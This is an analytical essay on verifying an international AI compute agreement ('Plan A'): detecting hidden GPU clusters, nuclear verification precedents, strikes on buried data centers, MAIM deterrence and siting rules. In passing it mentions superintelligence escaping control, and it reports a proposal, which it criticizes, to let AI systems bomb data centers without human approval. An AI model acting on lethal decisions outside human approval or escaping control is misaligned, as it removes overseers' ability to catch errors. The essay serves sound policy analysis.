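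In the discussion that followed the launch of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant proposed destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the factories that make them. The team replied that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot under a halt. By 2040 it could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be close to automating AI research. The team added that the answer was not obvious either way. The participant thought, without giving evidence, that spies would be more than 70 percent likely to discover the project and that most GPUs fail after about five years. The second point deserves more attention than it got. If it is right, a project that needs more than a decade would lose most of its chips before the halfway point and have to obtain more while auditors were watching.

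Outside readers have raised other objections. *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review on the *Bayesian Investor* blog that largely endorses the plan, says that the case against covert projects rests on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute they would need. The reviewer calls making all research public a great goal, but only if governments can suppress covert projects, and became more nervous about whether they can. Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, made the broader objection that so much detail can make a scenario seem more coherent than it is. The response says that events will obviously never follow the plan exactly, and that the value is in the planning.

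Krier's point applies to the numbers as well as the story. A figure like 98.5 percent is a judgment about an agreement that doesn't exist and that governments have not tried to carry out, although its precision makes it look like a measurement. Still, the ranges and most of the assumptions are published, so critics can find the weak ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan is fairly robust to partial or lower-quality implementation. That is probably true of the audits at declared sites, but less clearly true of the estimate for hidden ones, which falls quickly if a few inputs are worse than expected.

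### How much certainty is enough

Plan A applies a different standard from other researchers. It accepts a hidden project of half a million H100e, while they worry about projects of a few thousand.

One standard is near-certain detection, which requires the verifier to be 90 or 99 percent confident that the state has no significant cluster. In the example above, the verifier began at 90 percent and ended at 96 or 98, so it would meet a 95 percent standard but not a 99 percent one. To reach 99 percent from the same start, it would need to cut the chance that every method misses a real cluster to about 9 percent, which would be impossible if one security service could defeat all the methods together 39 percent of the time.

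The other standard is detection early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit of it. Verification could meet this standard even if it missed small violations. Panda and McKeon similarly describe the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material.

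Whether a verifier meets this standard depends on how long the violator needs. If the yearly chance of discovery is *r*, the project needs *T* years to become dangerous and a response takes *R* years:

chance of a timely warning = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T* − *R*)

| Yearly chance of discovery | Project needs 10 years, response takes 2 | Project needs 7 months, response takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7, roughly the nuclear record | 71% | 7% |
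| 1 in 2 | Over 99% | 29% |
| 9 in 10 | Almost 100% | 68% |

A verifier no better than the nuclear inspectors and spies of the past would do fairly well against the slow project in Plan A. Against a project that needs only one training run, even a verifier that finds nine sites in ten each year would find the site too late about a third of the time. Slowing down the hidden project helps more than searching better, which is the best argument for Plan A's emphasis on limiting algorithms.

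A warning is also useless unless governments agree that it is a warning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. The signs of a dangerous AI project are much more ambiguous, and the essay compares them to a launch warning that depends on a panel of experts known for disagreeing. It also criticizes Plan A for having no agreed procedure for settling disputes, which would leave the American and Chinese leaders to resolve them through bargaining and threats. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that governments muddling through case by case would still be better than the present situation.

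The criticism is fair, though making any large undeclared cluster a violation, whatever it computes, would remove some of the ambiguity.

### Worst cases on both sides

Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, warn against planning for the worst case. They argue that the greater the stakes, the harder it is for governments to dismiss such scenarios. Fear of a Soviet first strike shaped American planning throughout the Cold War. In AI, the equivalent fears are that a superintelligence escapes control or that an adversary crosses some threshold first. A government that plans for the worst case will find no search good enough, because a clever enough adversary could always have hidden one more site.

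The strongest reply is that nuclear arms control could tolerate cheating because a cheater gained little. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 warheads, the United States would still have had thousands with which to retaliate. AI may leave no such margin. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race which might end in a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. A secret project that automated its own research could make a small lead permanent, perhaps within months, and the size of a significant cluster shrinks every year as algorithms improve. On this view, no government should sign an agreement that leaves a 4 percent chance of a hidden cluster, because it would be accepting a 4 percent chance of losing everything.

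Much of this depends on what a superintelligence could do. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees a wide divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. No experiment has settled which view is right. If Lee is right, a hidden lead in AI would resemble a lead in another military technology, and the other side would have time to notice and catch up. If he is wrong, the margin could be close to zero.

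The reply also leaves out the worst case without an agreement. The United States and China are both developing frontier AI now, openly, with millions of chips and beyond anyone else's control, so a rival's doing so is a certainty rather than a 4 percent chance. A government that rejects an agreement because of what 29,000 hidden chips might do has to explain why the rival's unrestricted industry is safer. It could argue that it will stay ahead in an open race but might fall behind a secret project while its own developers are halted. That is a serious argument against a complete halt, but it has much less force against an agreement like Plan A, which allows the supervised industry to keep advancing.

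Early warning is therefore a reasonable standard where a large open industry continues and the hidden project needs years. A complete halt, or a deal that begins when AI systems already do most of the research, would need a standard much closer to certainty, which today's methods cannot meet. An agreement reached soon might well be one of these harder cases. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what data centers compute are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. These are the crudest methods governments have, and a halt is the kind of agreement that a small hidden cluster can most easily defeat.

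## What to do when a hidden site is built to survive attack

A verifier that finds a secret data center in time has not yet stopped it. Somebody has to act on the warning, and the action has to work:

chance of stopping a violation = chance of finding it in time × chance that somebody acts × chance that the action works

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has an 80 percent chance of finding a data center in a warehouse, that its leaders then have a 50 percent chance of ordering an attack, and that the attack has a 90 percent chance of working. The violator runs a 36 percent risk of losing the data center. If the data center is under a mountain, an attack might work only 30 percent of the time, and the risk falls to 12 percent even though the verifier is just as likely to find it. Leaders are also less willing to order an attack that will probably fail. If that halves the chance of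 an attack, the risk falls to 6 percent. Burial therefore weakens the threat behind an agreement even when everyone knows where the site is.

### Fordow after its discovery

Western governments exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, and inspectors then visited it regularly, so the site was known for nearly sixteen years. But it was under some 80 to 90 meters of rock, and only the United States had a conventional bomb with much chance of reaching it.

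Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. On June 22 American aircraft dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, partly because machines that spin so fast tolerate vibration badly. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, though no inspector has been inside to check.

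The tunnels near Isfahan were harder to attack. CNN reported that Dan Caine, the top American general, told senators the bombers had not used their largest bombs there because the tunnels were too deep.

The IAEA also lost track of Iran's uranium. Its last estimate, for June 13, 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much uranium there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran could have moved that amount in a few vehicles. The bombing added to gaps in the IAEA's knowledge that began in 2021, when Iran cut back its cooperation and the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges it made.

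Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. A deal in September 2025 to restore inspections collapsed within weeks, after UN sanctions returned. Nuclear sites came under attack again in a second war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before the IAEA board met this November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's refusal "stonewalling".

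Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels there. The agency still does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has also been digging under a mountain near Natanz, and outside analysts think the site may be deeper than Fordow. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that satellite images showed the work speeding up after the strikes.

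Iran lost its known capacity to enrich uranium in the strikes, as their supporters can fairly say. But IAEA inspectors could walk through a plant before the strikes, and now they face a missing stockpile and tunnels they have never entered. An attack on a buried data center could end the same way. If it missed part of the cluster, the state would probably expel the inspectors who might have found the rest.

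### How a buried data center differs

A data center under a mountain would depend on the outside world far more than Fordow did. The table compares a cluster of 29,000 H100s with a small centrifuge plant, assuming a diesel generator burns 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour.

| | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power, nearly all of which becomes heat | 30 kW | 38 MW |
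| Diesel for one day | 180 liters | 230,000 liters |
| Diesel for 100 days | 18 cubic meters | 23,000 cubic meters |
| Likely effect of a strong shock | Wrecks the spinning machines | May spare many of the chips |

One tanker truck could bring enough fuel to run the centrifuge plant for 100 days, while the data center would need more than 700 truckloads for the same period. The data center could keep running through a short power cut on stored fuel. For a whole training run, it needs a power line, a pipeline or its own reactor, plus a way to carry heat to the surface, and these remain exposed to attack however deep the halls are.

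A power cut stops the computing without destroying the chips. Developers regularly save a copy of a model in training, so they might lose a few hours of work and continue once the power returned. An attacker would therefore have to keep the power off, which could require repeated attacks. Cutting the fiber connection would matter much less, unless the cluster was split among several caverns. A buried data center would be easier to interrupt than Fordow and probably harder to destroy.

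### Attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, lost power and further damage from fire-suppression water. Iranian state media claimed the site in Bahrain supported American military and intelligence operations. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

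Six months after the drone strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

The cloud data centers Iran attacked were above ground, and Iran was fighting a war rather than enforcing an agreement. Still, the attacks gave other owners a reason to build underground. The Emirates are now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Brookings warns that such protection is costly and may not withstand sustained drone swarms or the loss of outside power.

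### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that fear of such attacks could keep the peace. A state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate its rivals militarily, so they would sabotage its AI projects before it gained that lead. Data centers are easier to attack than to defend because they are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Knowing this, no state would openly try to dominate the others.

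They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on data centers and their supply chains, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. To keep the arrangement stable, the three recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

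A state that knows its data centers are targets can bury or scatter them, as China did with its factories in the Third Front. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began an enrichment program that outsiders missed for nine years. If threats of attack lead states to hide their data centers, the threats become less credible over time and the verifier has more to search for.

Defenders of MAIM can reasonably argue that a state on the verge of a breakthrough could not hide in time, because a cavern takes years to dig. But this does not apply to a state that starts digging now. Defenders can also argue that rock does not stop malicious software such as Stuxnet, which wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in an underground hall at Natanz around 2010. A state can guard against such attacks, though, by isolating its network and checking its staff.

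It is also unclear how long an attack would delay advanced AI. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models attacks on computing power and concludes that the delay would be roughly one to five years. In its model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. Even destroying 90 percent of a country's chips achieves little by itself if its suppliers keep working. If the country's stock had been doubling every year, it would have 55 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had one year after the attack, and 89 percent after three years. The government could also take over the surviving chips and give nearly all of them to its leading developer, which in one of the modeled cases almost cancels the effect of the attack.

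The model describes a race in which the attacked state keeps building. Under an agreement that controls chip production, a violator could not easily replace 29,000 chips, so destroying a hidden cluster might set it back further than in that race. That advantage would be lost if the attack also ended the agreement, since the state could then use its declared data centers for the same purpose.

The debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, published CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*. The report considers what the United States or China might do if the other were about to build AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented it as a call to prepare for bombing Chinese data centers, and the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) ran the story under a headline calling the idea extremely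 reckless. But the report describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. At an event that week, Stokes said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps, which is sensible given how often analysts have misread suspicious buildings.

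### Plan A's exposed data centers

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead keep compute easy to destroy. Under the plan, the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them encrypted permission.

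If a state hides 1.5 percent of its chips in a mountain and leaves the rest in the open, the other side can threaten the exposed chips, which are worth about 66 times as much, without having to reach the hidden ones. But a threat so far out of proportion to the violation may be hard to believe.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that the threat of attack would work even against cheating at declared sites. Plan A limits software while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centers almost at once, perhaps while the violator's troops defended them.

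Davidson worries most about whether any government would choose to attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas Plan A needs a government to attack even though it will lose its own data centers in return. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because the plan leaves some older chips in storage, out of reach, and most of them are American. Davidson calculates that mutual destruction would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

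One fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would address the doubt about willpower but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm, and the record of false alarms in nuclear verification is a strong argument against it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a government could also use the same power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

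### When a bunker is honest

A state may bury a data center simply to protect it from attack. More than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centers in the United States in about a year, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), and any government would want to protect an investment of that size. A state might also move military work into a bunker for a legal reason, to keep a civilian site from becoming a target. Defense.info points out that a commercial data center becomes a liability if it also does significant military work.

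The more common it is for honest states to bury data centers, the less a verifier learns from finding a buried one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is cheating, and that 60 percent of cheating states would bury a data center. If only 5 percent of honest states would do the same, finding a buried data center raises the probability of cheating to 57 percent. If threats and drone attacks have persuaded 30 percent of honest states to bury theirs, the probability rises only to 18 percent. A government that threatens data centers therefore weakens the evidence it could get from finding a buried one.

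Even a state that buried a cluster with honest intentions could declare it, admit inspectors for years, and then expel them and start a forbidden training run protected by the rock. A verifier therefore has to consider what the site would allow the state to do as well as why the state built it.

### Siting rules and what they cost

An agreement could deal with hardened sites in advance, but every rule asks the state that accepts it to give something up.

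| Rule | What the verifier gains | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every hardened site | An unlisted bunker is a violation, whatever it holds | The locations of command posts and weapons stores |
| Keep AI chips out of hardened sites | No significant cluster can shelter behind rock | Protected computing for its military, and commercial data centers in old mines |
| Build large data centers above ground | Declared clusters stay easy to inspect and to disable | Protection from attackers who never signed the agreement |
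| Build them within the rival's reach, as in Plan A | A penalty even for a cluster nobody can reach | Control over much of its economy |

States probably would not accept a duty to declare every hardened site. The United States has command posts inside mountains, China reportedly has thousands of kilometers of tunnels for its missiles, and neither would give the other a complete map of these sites.

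A limit on chips in hardened sites is a better bargain, because the verifier does not need to know what else a bunker is for. The limit could be a power allowance instead of a total ban. One megawatt would run about 770 H100s, which might be enough for a command post. Inspectors could check the allowance from outside, as at other military bases. The agreement would also have to cap the number of such bunkers, since forty of them could together hold more than 29,000 chips.

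The rule on building above ground has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's missiles, so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002, partly because it wanted defenses against countries outside the treaty. Data centers also need protection from attackers outside an agreement, as Amazon's losses show. A workable rule might allow walls, nets and jammers against drones but prohibit deep burial.

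Plan A's rule has the greatest drawbacks. Brookings warns that data centers abroad give the host country leverage over their owner, and that no deal with the host can guarantee their physical safety. Under Plan A, both the host and the rival would have such leverage.

### Responses short of force

In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The United States protested and made further arms agreements depend on the radar's removal, but did not attack it. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Diplomacy succeeded, but six years would be far too long to stop an AI training run that takes 100 days.

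Withholding permission from chips that need it to run would be much faster. This would probably not reach the hidden chips, but the verifier's side could switch off a share of the declared ones, starting with 5 percent and adding more each week. Unlike bombing, this is reversible, so the harm from a mistake would be some lost computing time.

The injured side could also allow itself as much extra compute as the violator had hidden. That would remove the violator's advantage within days and wouldn't need anyone's consent. This response makes sense if the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, but if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, a second project adds to the danger.

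Trade sanctions would work more slowly, by denying the hidden site spare parts and replacements for failed chips. Sanctions can also cause the verifier to lose access, as happened when the inspection deal with Iran failed, so governments should try to keep sanctions separate from inspections.

An agreement should also give a violator a way to return to compliance. It could allow a state 30 days to declare a hidden cluster and move the chips to an inspected site, with no penalty beyond closer monitoring. A state that hid its chips out of fear might accept, especially if the other side promised not to attack declared data centers, but one that hid them to get ahead would probably refuse or use the 30 days to finish its training run. The state should therefore have to switch the chips off before the 30 days begin.
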